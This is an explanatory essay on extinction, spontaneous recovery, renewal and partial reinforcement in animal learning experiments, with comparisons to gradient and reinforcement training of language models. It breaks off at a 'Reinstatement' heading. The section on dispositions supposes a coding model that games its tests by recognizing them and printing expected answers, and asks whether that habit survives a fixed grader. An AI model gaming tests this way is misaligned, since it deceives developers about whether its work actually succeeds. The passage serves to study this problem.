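# Extinction, spontaneous recovery and partial reinforcement, and what they suggest about trained AI models

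## Reinforcement in animals and reward in gradient training

In the psychology of learning, extinction is the decline of a learned response after the food or other outcome that used to follow it stops coming. An extinguished response often returns after a rest, without new training, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery. A response that was rewarded only some of the time often lasts longer once rewards stop than one that was rewarded every time, which is called the partial reinforcement extinction effect. The classic experiments used dogs, rats and pigeons. The findings may also have some bearing on AI models, because developers shape a model's behavior with something they call reward, and they sometimes stop rewarding a behavior that they rewarded earlier. It is far from obvious whether the resemblance goes beyond the shared word, and judging that takes some vocabulary from both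 fields.

### Learning from signals and learning from consequences

Pavlovian conditioning is learning that one event signals another. Ivan Pavlov, a Russian physiologist, studied it by measuring saliva, which a dog produces without any training when food enters its mouth. *Conditioned Reflexes* (Pavlov, 1927) describes a minor operation that moved the opening of a salivary duct to the outside of the dog's cheek or chin, where an experimenter could collect the saliva and measure it in drops. Pavlov chose a gland over a muscle because saliva is easy to measure exactly and because an observer measuring it is less tempted to read human feelings into the dog.

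In Pavlov's best-known demonstration, a dog had several times heard a metronome and immediately received food. When the metronome then beat without food, the dog began to salivate after 9 seconds and produced eleven drops within 45 seconds. It also turned toward the place where the food usually appeared and licked its lips. The metronome had become a cue, or "conditioned stimulus". Even the sight of food is a learned cue. Pavlov reported that a colleague, Zitovich, raised puppies on milk alone and then showed them bread and meat. The puppies did not salivate at the sight of such food until they had eaten it several times.

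Pavlov concluded from experiments on timing that the cue must begin before the food or acid. Another colleague, Krestovnikov, put acid in a dog's mouth and presented the smell of vanillin 5 to 10 seconds later. He did this 427 times, and the smell never came to produce salivation. When he put the smell first, 20 pairings were enough, though he used a different smell, so the comparison isn't exact. A buzzer that followed food had still not worked after 374 pairings, while one that preceded food worked after a single pairing. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner later reviewed the dispute over Pavlov's rule in *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938). He noted that Clark Hull, another American psychologist, thought learning in the reverse order possible, but he found Hull's two examples unconvincing.

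Skinner's own experiments used operant conditioning, in which the food depends on what the animal does. His rat got nothing until it pressed a lever, whereas Pavlov's dog got its food whether or not it salivated at the metronome.

Skinner put a hungry rat in a dark, soundproof box with a small brass lever on one wall above a food tray. Untrained rats press such a lever from one to ten or more times an hour. He first had a dispenser drop 50 to 200 pellets into the tray, until the rat went to the tray when it heard the dispenser and seldom at other times. Then he connected the lever so that each press delivered a pellet.

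He ran 78 rats this way. Three pressed only about once an hour and had learned nothing after three hours. Of the 75 that did learn, the slowest made its first press after five minutes, its second 51½ minutes later, and its third and fourth after gaps of 47½ and 25 minutes. But after that it pressed at intervals of 43, 21, 28, 10, 10 and 15 seconds, and continued at a fairly steady pace. Twenty of the rats reached nearly their full rate straight after the first pellet.

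Skinner concluded that a single pellet can be enough. He acknowledged that, because every press earned food, a second press might have been one of the chance presses that untrained rats make, in which case the learning took two pellets. He thought the immediate jumps were too common for that explanation. The result also depends on the earlier training with the dispenser, whose sound came at the instant of the press, before the food reached the rat's mouth. Skinner reported that without this training he could not get the sudden jump consistently.

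The pellet is a reinforcer. In *Schedules of Reinforcement*, Skinner and his colleague Charles Ferster (1957) used the word for a change in the environment that follows a behavior and makes the animal more likely to repeat it. Because the definition depends only on this effect, experimenters find out by trial which events reinforce. The results vary with the animal's condition, and food is a much stronger reinforcer for a hungry rat than for a full one. Pavlov similarly found that a dog that had recently eaten learned cues slowly or not at all.

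### Schedules of reinforcement

Under continuous reinforcement, every response earns the reinforcer. Under partial reinforcement, only some responses do, and a schedule is the rule that determines which. In a foreword to the 1957 book, the psychologist Carl Cheney recounts that Skinner came to schedules when he was running low on homemade pellets one Saturday afternoon. He limited the rats to one pellet a minute, and to his surprise they pressed the lever more.

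Ferster and Skinner described many schedules, of which four are basic:

- On a fixed-ratio schedule, the reinforcer follows a set number of responses, for instance every hundredth.
- On a variable-ratio schedule, the required number varies at random around a set average.
- On a fixed-interval schedule, the reinforcer follows the first response after a set time has passed since the last reinforcer.
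- On a variable-interval schedule, that waiting time varies at random around a set average.

Continuous reinforcement is unusual outside a laboratory. *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, published in *American Scientist*, points out that few of the things people do always "pay off".

Partial and continuous reinforcement are hard to compare because they require different amounts of practice per reward. A rat on a fixed ratio of 100 makes a hundred presses for each pellet, while a rat on continuous reinforcement makes one. If both rats earn the same number of pellets, the first has made a hundred times as many presses, so an experimenter can match them on pellets or on presses but not on both.

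### How experimenters measure responding

Skinner mainly measured rate, the number of responses per unit of time. A pen moved up one step each time the animal pressed the lever, while the paper moved beneath it at a constant speed. The line was therefore steeper when the animal pressed faster and flat when it stopped. He recorded almost nothing else about each press, and he believed that recording so little had let one person study about two million responses in six years.

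Other experimenters measure how long an animal takes to run down an alley. In *Individual differences in proactive interference in rats (Rattus Norvegicus)*, an experimenter used a stopwatch to time rats running the 106 centimeters from a start box to a goal box, which held five small food pellets on rewarded runs. In an alley, partial reinforcement means putting food in the goal box on only some runs.

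Studies of fear usually measure freezing. In *Synaptic Plasticity and NO-cGMP-PKG Signaling Regulate Pre- and Postsynaptic Alterations*, rats heard a 20-second tone three times, each time with a one-second foot shock at its end. Separate groups heard the tone again a day, a week or a month later in a dark box that smelled of peppermint, presumably so that fear of the original box would not mix with fear of the tone. Freezing meant making no movement except breathing, and each rat's score was the percentage of the tone it spent frozen.

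These measures can't be converted into one another. A rat with a lever sets its own pace, so its persistence after the food stops is measured by the rate or total number of presses. In an alley, the experimenter decides how many runs there are, and persistence is measured by running speed. A claim that one group of animals "persisted longer" than another needs to name the measure.

### Gradient training

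The AI models discussed here are mostly large language models. A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the function again. Training changes the weights, which changes the probabilities.

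Training needs a number to improve. The loss measures how far the model's output is from what its developers want. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token: a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11. The gradient of the loss tells, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The training program then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

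new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training consists of a great many such steps.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of the behavior they want, such as questions with good answers. Each step makes the example answers more probable. This procedure doesn't use rewards or the model's own attempts.

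Reinforcement learning starts from those attempts. The model produces an answer, and a grader gives it a number, the reward. The grader may be a program that runs tests, a person, or a second model trained to predict people's judgments. A policy gradient method turns the rewards into changes of the weights. ("Policy" is the field's word for the probabilities with which a model chooses its actions.) In its simplest form the step for one attempt is:

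change in weights = η × advantage × gradient of log π(attempt)

Here π(attempt) is the probability that the model gave to the attempt it made, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more probable. The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, often the average reward of a group of attempts at the same task. The update makes the attempt more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

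Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times, gets it right twice, and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. Now suppose all eight answers are right. Every attempt earns full marks, every advantage is zero, and the rewards for this problem do not move the weights at all. The same happens if all eight are wrong. (Practical methods add refinements, such as a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model, and these can still move the weights.)

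The simplest case shows what drives the change. Let a model choose between two actions, X and Y, and let p be the probability of X. Let a single weight, θ, control the choice, with θ equal to the logarithm of p/(1 − p). When the model picks X, the gradient of the log probability is 1 − p; when it picks Y, the gradient is −p. Weight each case by its probability and its advantage, with the same baseline for both, and the baseline cancels out:

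average change in θ = η × p(1 − p) × (reward for X − reward for Y)

So the direction of the change depends on which action earns more reward, not on the absolute size of the rewards. The factor p(1 − p) makes the change small when the model almost always or almost never chooses X. Reward here is a number used to calculate the update, and the model need not receive it the way a rat receives a food pellet.

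### Learning without any change in the weights

A language model's behavior can also change in response to its input while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. If the input contains a few examples of an unfamiliar format, the model will usually follow that format in its answer. The model may also try something else if the input shows that three attempts at a task have failed. Because the weights haven't changed, these effects don't carry over to a new conversation without that text.

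The two kinds of learning can both occur in the same training run. During reinforcement learning on a long task, a model may read error messages and adjust its approach within a single attempt, and the training program then changes the weights based on how the attempt turned out. But each kind needs its own evidence. An experiment that writes a history of rewards into a model's input, and then has the rewards stop, shows how the model responds to that text. It doesn't show how gradient training would change the weights after a similar change in reward.

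A disposition here is a trained model's tendency to behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. Suppose a coding model earns reward whenever its program passes a set of tests. Some of its programs pass by recognizing the tests and printing the expected answers, and because the grader catches this only some of the time, the model acquires a disposition to cheat when a task is hard. The developers then fix the grader so that cheating no longer earns reward, and they continue training. The disposition might fade, persist (perhaps for longer because the old grader rewarded it only sometimes), or stop showing in the model's behavior and return later.

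## Extinction: how behavior declines when reinforcement stops

Psychologists use "extinction" for both a procedure and its usual result. In the Pavlovian procedure, the experimenter repeatedly presents a cue with nothing after it until, as *Role Played by the Passage of Time in Reversal Learning* describes, the cue no longer produces the response. In the operant procedure, the animal can still respond, but responding no longer earns anything, as when a rat presses a lever and gets no pellet. Here, "extinction training" means the procedure and "extinction" means the decline in responding, because one can occur without the other.

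Behavior analysts, who use conditioning methods in therapy, define operant extinction as making the reinforcer no longer depend on the response. They commonly do this by withholding the reinforcer, according to *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* (ABA stands for applied behavior analysis). But the definition also covers giving food away, so that the rat gets just as much whether it presses or not. *Resistance to Extinction*, a textbook chapter, reports that when an experimenter named Hammond did this, his rats stopped pressing too. Free food usually works more slowly than no food, but it is about as effective in the long run, according to the chapter.

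### Other reasons for a response to fade

Extinction differs from forgetting, which needs only time. A trained rat that presses less after a month in its home cage may have forgotten something, but it has not gone through extinction, because it never pressed without getting food. *Resistance to Extinction* argues that extinction can't be simple forgetting because animals relearn an extinguished response quickly. That argument is weak by itself, since people also relearn forgotten material quickly. A better test is to compare an animal that has gone through extinction with one that spent the same time away from the cue.

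Habituation is the weakening of an untrained reaction to a repeated stimulus. A rat jumps the first time it hears a sudden loud noise and jumps less the twentieth time. Nobody paired the noise with food or shock, so the rat isn't learning that an expected outcome no longer follows it.

In satiation the food still comes, but the animal has had enough of it. A rat presses more slowly after a large meal and returns to its old rate when it is hungry again. *A bout analysis of operant response disruption* (Brackney, Cheung and Sanabria, 2017) compared how extinction, free reinforcement and feeding before the session each disrupted rats' responding.

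Punishment adds something unpleasant after the response, such as the slap on the paw that rats received from the lever in one of Skinner's experiments. Solomon (1964) reviewed such experiments and found that the effect on a previously rewarded habit depends heavily on the punishment's intensity. In rats, cats and dogs, the results change in an orderly way as the shock increases from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes.

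Punishment and extinction are not sharply distinct. Losing an expected pellet is presumably unpleasant, and *Resistance to Extinction* suggests treating ordinary extinction training as a mild punishment. The chapter cites an experiment by Boe and Church in which mild punishers did about as well as extinction alone, while stronger ones worked faster. Definitions of punishment do not clearly separate the two either. Church (1963) quotes an early one by the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who called a state of affairs "annoying" if the animal does nothing to preserve it and often acts to end it, a description that might well fit an empty food tray.

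Counterconditioning pairs the cue with a new outcome of the opposite kind. A tone that used to come before a shock now comes before food, and the animal's fear gives way to interest in eating. Omission training is a related operant procedure in which the experimenter rewards the animal for withholding a response. In an experiment by Sheffield, dogs got a reward if they did not immediately salivate at food.

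These processes often occur together. Someone who sees only that a rat presses less than last week can't tell which of them is responsible.

### The usual course, and the extinction burst

Responding normally falls fast at the start of extinction and more slowly later. In *Dopamine and Calcium Dynamics in the Nucleus Accumbens Core during Food Seeking*, rats had learned to press a lever for two tasty pellets and a four-second light. After six sessions in which pressing produced neither, they pressed far less than on the last day of training. They also pressed less on a second lever that had never produced anything, so part of the drop was probably a general loss of interest in levers.

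An average response rate can hide how the decline happens, because animals and people tend to respond in bouts with pauses in between. Falligant, Cero and colleagues (2025) studied human participants in *TEMPORAL DYNAMICS OF EXTINCTION-INDUCED BEHAVIOR* and attributed the decline to longer pauses between bouts, with people returning to the task less and less often.

Responding sometimes rises before it falls, and psychologists call this rise an extinction burst. *Intravenous fentanyl self-administration in male and female C57BL/6J and DBA/2J mice* describes mice that had learned to press a lever for the opioid fentanyl. In the first session without the drug, they pressed significantly more than before. By the seventh, they pressed significantly less than in the first.

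The extinction burst occurs less consistently than the standard warnings to parents and therapists suggest. In *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (1995), Lerman and Iwata examined 113 sets of data from treatments that used extinction and found a burst in 24% of them. The burst appeared in 36% of cases where extinction was the only treatment and 12% of cases where therapists combined it with something else, such as rewarding another behavior. In *Side effects of extinction* (1999), Lerman, Iwata and Wallace examined 41 data sets from people in treatment for self-injury and found a burst in 62% of cases with extinction alone and 15% with combined treatment.

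How often bursts occur depends on how they are defined. Lerman and Iwata required that responding in at least one of the first three treatment sessions exceed its level in every one of the last five sessions before treatment. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* points out that this is a demanding standard, since the behavior was still earning its reinforcer in those five sessions. But responding can also meet the standard by chance. If treatment had no effect and responding varied randomly, the highest of the eight sessions would be one of the last three 37.5% of the time. Extinction presumably lowers responding by then, which makes chance bursts rarer. Still, a figure of 36% doesn't establish that stopping the reinforcer increases responding.

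Results from animal experiments are mixed too. Katz and Lattal (2020), in *An experimental analysis of the extinction‐induced response burst*, put nine pigeons through at least five cycles that included extinction. They found one increase in overall response rate and inconsistent increases in the first minute. Fisher, Greer and colleagues (2022), in *Basic and applied research on extinction bursts*, call the published estimates "highly disparate".

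Some bursts may occur simply because the animal no longer stops to eat. If a rat takes five seconds to eat each pellet and then waits five seconds before pressing again, it presses six times a minute. When the food stops, the same five-second wait results in twelve presses a minute. This would help explain why bursts seem more common when the animal had been getting food for every press or every few presses, and it doesn't require the rat to be frustrated.

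### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published what became the standard formula for Pavlovian learning. Each cue has an associative strength, V, which stands for how strongly it predicts the reinforcer. After each trial the strength of a cue changes as follows:

change in V = learning rate × (λ − total V)

Here λ is the most strength the reinforcer can support, for example 1 if food comes and 0 if it doesn't. "Total V" is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. The difference in the brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the animal expected from the cues. The learning rate depends on how noticeable the cue is and on the reinforcer.

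If a tone has strength 1 and the learning rate is 0.2, the error on the first trial without food is 0 − 1, so the strength falls by 0.2, to 0.8. On the second trial the error is −0.8, so the strength falls by 0.16, to 0.64. After a third trial it is 0.51. Each trial removes a fifth of the remaining strength, so the strength after n trials is 0.8 to the power n, or about 0.11 after ten. This produces the familiar curve with large early drops.

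Under this rule, extinction simply reverses learning. A cue's history matters only through its current V, so a cue at zero is the same as one the animal has never met. If the food comes back, a new tone, starting at 0, needs eleven trials to get above 0.9, while the extinguished tone, starting at 0.11, needs ten. After complete extinction, relearning would take exactly as long as the original learning. Real animals usually relearn much faster, so the rule must be missing something.

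It also has trouble with the size of the reward, because it predicts that responding will last longer after larger rewards. If a larger meal supports a strength of 2, the strength falls without food to 1.6, then 1.28, then 1.02, so it takes three trials to reach about where a cue for the smaller meal began. But according to *Resistance to Extinction*, Roberts and Amsel each found that larger rewards led to faster extinction when every response had earned one. The chapter adds that more training of this kind also seems to speed up extinction.

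The rule implies that extinction completely unlearns a cue that is alone, but unlearning is much less complete if the surroundings also count as a cue and come to signal "no food". Suppose the tone has strength 1 and the experimenter carries out extinction training in a new box, which starts at 0 and has the same learning rate. After one trial the tone is at 0.8 and the box at −0.2. The total is now 0.6, so each loses another 0.12 on the next trial. As the total shrinks toward zero, the tone approaches 0.5 and the box −0.5. Learning then stops, because the box cancels the tone's remaining strength and leaves no error.

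### Changed surroundings, withheld responses and competing ones

A rat may also press less because the situation no longer resembles the one in which pressing was reinforced. *Resistance to Extinction* describes an experiment in which Welker and McAuley trained four groups of rats identically, in a box with wood shavings on the floor, a light above the lever and steady background noise. They then stopped reinforcement for all four groups. The group for which nothing else changed took longest to stop pressing. Rats that traveled to the box in an unfamiliar way stopped sooner. The two groups that stopped soonest had no noise or light, and paper instead of shavings. All four groups had lost the same reinforcer, so a good part of the difference came from the cues.

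Taking away the food also changes the animal's situation, which complicates any measurement of extinction. O. Hobart Mowrer and Helen Jones built a theory on this idea, proposing that the animal persists until it can tell extinction from training. The theory explains rather well why rats trained with large meals stop sooner than rats trained with small ones. A large meal differs more from no meal than a small one does, so the rat notices the change sooner. But the theory needs an independent measure of how similar training and extinction are. Without one, it is too easy to decide after the fact that the animals that stopped first faced the bigger change.

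Clark Hull thought that the animal learns to withhold the response. In his account, every lever press causes a little fatigue, which builds up as the rat presses and fades when it rests. Once the food stops, nothing strengthens the habit, but the fatigue keeps building until it outweighs the habit and the rat pauses. The relief from fatigue reinforces the pause, so the rat learns a little restraint. The fatigue then fades and the rat starts pressing again, but the learned restraint remains. After enough rounds, this restraint matches the habit and the rat stops pressing.

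Hull's theory fits the finding that responses requiring more effort extinguish faster. It fits poorly with the effect of long training, because under the theory hundreds of rewarded presses should build a habit that takes longer to outweigh.

Edwin Guthrie, another American psychologist of the period, explained extinction through competing movements, without appealing to fatigue or relief. In his account, when pressing the lever no longer brings a reward, the rat does other things near it, such as sniffing or turning away, and these replace pressing. Fowler and Miller tested the importance of competing movements by shocking rats as they reached the goal box of an alley. Some were shocked on the front paws, which made them jerk backward, and others on the hind paws, which made them lurch forward. Both groups received the same shock at the same point in the alley and could have avoided it by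 staying away, but the front-paw group stopped running sooner.

Competition between movements can't be the whole explanation, though. Scavio trained rabbits to blink at a cue by pairing it with a mild shock near the eye. The same cue later interfered with their learning to move their jaws for food, even though a rabbit can blink and chew at the same time. In Abram Amsel's theory, which centers on emotion, an animal is frustrated when it doesn't get an expected reward, and it comes to avoid the place where it expects to be frustrated.

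Each of these explanations could account for part of the decline. A falling response rate is consistent with a weaker association, a noticed change in the situation, learned restraint or a competing habit, and the theories' predictions differ mainly in unusual experiments.

### Extinction without making the response

In Hull's account, extinction requires the animal to respond without reward, because otherwise no fatigue builds up. Seward and Levy trained rats to run down an alley to food, then placed some of them directly in the empty goal box, so that they found no food there without having made an unrewarded run. Back at the start of the alley, these rats still stopped running sooner than rats that had spent the time in a neutral box. Psychologists call this latent extinction. Heyes, Jaldow and Dawson found a similar effect in rats that watched other rats go through extinction. The observers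 later stopped responding sooner themselves.

Latent extinction seemed to support Edward Tolman's rival view that rats learn what to expect in a place. On this view, a rat that has found the goal box empty has no reason to run to it. Goodman and Packard (2019), in *There Is More Than One Kind of Extinction Learning*, argue that both sides described a real process. Their evidence comes mostly from experiments in their own laboratory that temporarily switched off parts of the brain.

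Before some sessions, the experimenters infused a local anesthetic into either the rats' hippocampus, which is important for learning about places, or their dorsolateral striatum, which is important for automatic habits. Rats with the hippocampus switched off learned less from sitting in the empty goal box and later ran to it faster than untreated rats did. Switching off the striatum had no such effect. When the rats instead ran to the empty box themselves, switching off the striatum made them slow to give up, while switching off the hippocampus made little difference.

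The effect of extinction training also depended on what the rat had first learned. In a maze shaped like a plus sign, some rats always found food in the same arm, whichever side they started from. Others had to make the same turn every time, so the food's location varied. Both kinds of extinction training, running without reward and confinement in the empty arm, worked on the rats that had learned a place. Running without reward also worked on the rats that had learned a turn, but confinement had no significant effect on them.

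Goodman and Packard caution that nobody has definitively shown Hull's mechanism at work in one case and Tolman's in the other. The practical lesson is better supported than the theory. Learning that the food is gone reduces a response that depends on expecting food in that place, but may do nothing to a habit of turning left. "The reinforcer no longer follows the response" is also a slightly too narrow description of what causes extinction, since the rats in the goal box learned that the food was gone without first making any response.

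### Avoidance: training that doesn't extinguish

Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne published the classic opposite case in 1953. They put dogs in a box with two compartments and a barrier between them. A signal came on, and ten seconds later a very strong shock ran through the floor, unless the dog had already jumped to the other side. The dogs soon jumped at the signal every time. The experimenters then disconnected the shock and ran 200 more trials, ten a day. The dogs kept jumping and generally got faster.

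Whether this was extinction training depends on the definition. By the behavior analysts' definition it was, because the shock no longer depended on what the dog did. But the reinforcer for jumping had been the absence of shock, and that still followed every jump. A dog that jumps within a few seconds has the same experience whether or not the shock is connected, and it doesn't stay put long enough to find out.

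The Rescorla–Wagner rule fits this result better if the jump counts as a cue for safety, like the box in the earlier example. With the signal at 1 and the jump at −1, the total is zero, so when no shock arrives there is no error to learn from, and the fear that causes the jump persists. If the jump isn't counted as a cue, the rule gets the result badly wrong. The signal came on 200 times with no shock after it, and at a learning rate of 0.2 its strength should have been negligible after 20 or 30.

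If the dogs kept jumping only because they didn't know the shocks had stopped, it should be easy to teach them. On some trials, Solomon and his colleagues blocked the way with a sheet of glass, so that the dogs had to stay through the signal and the harmless ten seconds after it. Only a minority of the dogs stopped jumping. The rest may have had too few of these trials, or they may have learned only that the box was safe with the glass in place.

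An animal's behavior while it waits seems to affect how soon it stops avoiding. *Resistance to Extinction* describes an experiment in which Baum and a colleague kept rats from leaving the place where they had earlier received shocks. Rats in that position usually freeze, but the experimenters pushed some of them around to keep them moving, and those rats gave up the avoidance response sooner. Avoidance also doesn't always last as it did in Solomon's dogs. In *AVOIDANCE CONDITIONING*, a thesis on rats in a simpler one-way box, Bagne found that avoidance did extinguish. Some rats stopped avoiding because they relaxed, and others because they froze, though the ones that froze were presumably still afraid.

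## Spontaneous recovery and other ways extinguished behavior returns

An extinguished response often comes back without further reinforcement. Pavlov demonstrated this within a single lecture. He sounded a metronome for 30 seconds every two minutes without feeding the dog, and on the last of these trials the dog took 13 seconds to begin salivating and produced three drops. When he sounded the metronome again 23 minutes later, the dog began salivating after 5 seconds and produced six drops.

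That extinction was only partial. Macmillan's textbook figure, *Extinction and spontaneous recovery of conditioned salivation*, uses data from one of Pavlov's series in which extinction went further. A dog saw meat powder out of its reach every three minutes and did not salivate at the fifth or sixth showing. After two hours without seeing the powder, it salivated again, though less than at first.

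Spontaneous recovery is the return of an extinguished response after time has passed. Pavlov believed that every well-established response returns to full strength, after anything from a few minutes to a number of hours. Later experiments give much stronger evidence that extinguished responses return than that all of them do or that they follow his timetable.

### How recovery grows with time

Quirk (2002), in *Memory for Extinction of Conditioned Fear Is Long-lasting*, measured how rats' extinguished fear of a tone recovers over two weeks. He paired the tone with a foot shock seven times and then played it 20 times without the shock, which extinguished the rats' freezing. Separate groups of rats heard the tone again after delays of 0 to 14 days. The longer the delay, the more they froze, and by day 10 the fear had recovered completely.

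New learning can't explain the rise in fear, because according to *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, the rats spent the delay in their home cages, where they heard no tone and received no shock. A change of cue or surroundings can't explain it either, because conditioning, extinction and testing all took place in the same setting. Fear sometimes grows with time even without extinction, which psychologists call incubation. Quirk also tested rats that had gone through conditioning only, and found that incubation did not account for the rise.

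Another design compares two cues in the same animal. The experimenter extinguishes one cue early and the other late, then tests both in one session. If the animal responds more to the cue extinguished earlier, its general state that day can't explain the difference, because that state was the same for both cues. Experimenters have found spontaneous recovery this way too. The Rescorla–Wagner rule doesn't predict spontaneous recovery, because under that rule a cue's strength changes only during trials, not in the time between them.

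Recovery time varies considerably. In *Appetitive behavioral traits and stimulus intensity influence maintenance of conditioned fear*, rats froze no more 24 hours after extinction than they had at the end of it. At 21 days, the amount of freezing depended on whether the original shock had been 0.7 or 1.0 milliamperes. In *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions*, rats learned to fear a box instead of a tone. The experimenters tested them a day after extinction and again 7, 14, 21 or 28 days later, with six to nine rats at each delay. They concluded that extinction had suppressed the fear only temporarily.

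Fear is harder to measure in people than in rats, partly because different measures of it don't agree. *The impact of distal stress on the spontaneous recovery* describes 112 participants who had learned that one cue signaled something unpleasant and another did not. By the end of extinction training, they reacted to both cues alike. At a later test, they again expected the unpleasant event more after the first cue than after the second, a large difference of 1.35 standard deviations. The differences in reported fear and startle were much smaller (0.29 and 0.25), and skin sweating showed no recovery. Recovery was no larger in people who came back after two weeks than in those who came back the next day, contrary to what Quirk's results in rats would suggest.

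Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, collected 242 studies and found no common procedure. Most tested people about 24 hours after extinction, and the reviewers think this delay might produce the strongest effects. They did not calculate an average effect, because the studies differed too much and nearly all of them tested some special treatment. The review therefore doesn't provide a trustworthy figure for how much fear returns without such treatment.

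### Renewal

Renewal is the return of an extinguished response when the surroundings differ from those of extinction training. In the basic experiment, a rat learns to fear a tone in one box, then goes through extinction in a second box that looks and smells different. The rat fears the tone again when it returns to the first box. Milad and Quirk (2011) cite a 1983 experiment by Mark Bouton and D. A. King for this finding.

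Psychologists name the designs with three letters, for the places of training, extinction and test. The basic experiment is ABA. In ABC, the test happens somewhere new. In AAB, training and extinction happen in one place and the test in another.

The designs matter because a rat in the ABA experiment both leaves the place where the reinforcer stopped and returns to the place where it used to come. In ABC and AAB, the rat only leaves the place where the reinforcer stopped. If leaving that place is enough to bring the response back, all three designs should produce renewal.

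Khoo, Sciascia and colleagues (2020) tested all three designs in *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*. The three places were versions of a test chamber. One, for instance, had black walls, a smooth floor and a lemon smell, and another had clear walls, a wire mesh floor and an almond smell. Rats heard two ten-second sounds, a clicker and white noise, 16 times each per session. One of the sounds came with a little fluid in a port, which was 15% alcohol for 36 rats and 10% sugar water for 33. After 19 training sessions, the rats had 12 sessions in which the sounds played without any fluid. The experimenters counted how often a rat poked its head into the port during the sound and subtracted the number of times it did so in the ten seconds before.

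They also listed earlier experiments with food, sugar or drugs that compared the designs. The table below combines their result with a count from that list.

| Design | Rats that responded more after the change of place (Khoo and colleagues) | Earlier experiments that found renewal |
|---|---|---|
| ABA | 19 of 23 | 15 of 15 |
| ABC | 15 of 23 | 9 of 9, one of them with sugar but not with alcohol |
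| AAB | 6 of 23 | 5 of 11 |

ABA renewal is clearly more dependable than ABC renewal. In these rats, ABC renewal was three to four times smaller and just missed statistical significance, even with the alcohol and sugar groups combined. Rats in the sugar group averaged 2.9 extra port visits at the end of extinction, 7.5 in the new place and 12 back in the training place. Even the 7.5 may overstate ABC renewal, because Khoo and colleagues compared it with the last extinction sessions, and a little spontaneous recovery since then could have contributed.

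AAB renewal did not appear. The sugar group responded equally in both places, while the alcohol group responded significantly less in the changed surroundings, the opposite of renewal. The experimenters suggest that the original learning may have carried over poorly to a chamber the rats had visited only once, before training began. They also suggest that one laboratory may have found AAB renewal of lever pressing, where others did not, because it had fed its rats in the test chamber before training, so the chamber already signaled food.

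Part of the strength of ABA renewal therefore seems to come from the training place itself. Khoo and colleagues saw a sign of this in the early extinction sessions, when rats still in the training place visited the port more often than rats that had been moved.

Renewal can be dependable but small. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) trained six rats to press the middle one of five levers for condensed milk. By the end of training, the rats pressed it 3 to 20 times a minute. After six sessions without milk in a different chamber, most pressed less than once every two minutes. Back in the original chamber, five of the six pressed more in the first session, but none exceeded a quarter of its old rate, and the increase was gone after two sessions. The rats had spread their presses over the other levers during extinction, and when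 they returned to the original chamber, most distributed their presses more as they had in training.

### What counts as a change of surroundings

Experimenters usually change the box's smell, walls and floor all at once, so their results don't show which of these an animal treats as its surroundings. The animal's own condition, such as hunger, can play the same role. In one experiment listed by Khoo and colleagues, rats that had stopped pressing for food while hungry started again when they were full, because they had originally learned to press when full.

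*Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* (Peschken, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of surroundings against each other. Seven pigeons moved freely in a plus-shaped arena 3.5 meters across. Each arm had its own colored lighting and a large screen showing a shape. The birds worked at small touchscreens near the floor, where the background color could also change.

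In each session a pigeon learned which of two new pictures earned food. This took about 22 trials, always on a white background. The bird then moved to a touchscreen in another arm, with a new background color, where pecking that picture no longer produced food. Extinction took about 26 trials. A minute later, the experimenters tested the bird either in the original arm with the new background color or in the extinction arm with a white background.

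The pigeons made about 14 renewed responses when the white background returned and about 7 when they returned to the arm, even though most definitions of context would favor the arm, since it surrounds the bird the whole time.

The experimenters then weakened the link between the background color and the missing food by showing the color only with the dot that a bird pecked to start a trial. The screen turned white before the pictures appeared. This shortened the bird's exposure to the color by only three or four seconds per trial, but restoring the old background no longer produced renewal. Peschken and colleagues conclude that animals learn what counts as context by the same rules as they learn about any other cue. On this view, anything present when expected food fails to arrive, even a colored screen, can come to control extinction.

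The comparison has a weakness, because all the birds did the first experiment before the second, and renewal shrank with repetition. The experimenters estimated statistically that it fell from about ten responses in the first session of a given kind to fewer than two in the fourth. Practice might therefore explain some of the disappearance of renewal in the second experiment. The drop was very large for a practice effect after at least 15 days of rest, but testing half the birds in the reverse order would have settled the question.

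### Habits and goal-directed actions

A rat may press a lever because it wants the pellet or out of habit when it sees the lever. To tell which, experimenters let the rat eat pellets and then inject it with a substance that makes it sick, so that it comes to dislike them. They then let it press the lever without giving it pellets. A rat that was pressing for the pellet now presses less than rats that still like pellets, while a rat that was pressing out of habit presses as much as before.

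*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes experiments in which Bouton and Steinfeld used this test to find out exactly what returns in renewal. Some rats got a little lever training, which made pressing a goal-directed action, and others got a lot, which made it a habit. The experimenters gave half of each group an aversion to the pellets, extinguished lever pressing in a second chamber, and then tested the rats.

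In the original chamber, both kinds of pressing returned unchanged, and rats whose long training had made pressing a habit pressed whether or not they disliked pellets. Pressing also returned in a third chamber, but there these rats pressed less if they disliked pellets, so their habit had come back as a goal-directed action. Bouton concludes that habits are tied to the place where an animal formed them, while goal-directed actions carry over to other places fairly well.

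A returning response may therefore look like the old one but depend on something else. An experimenter who only counted lever presses in the third chamber would have seen renewal but missed this difference.

### Reinstatement

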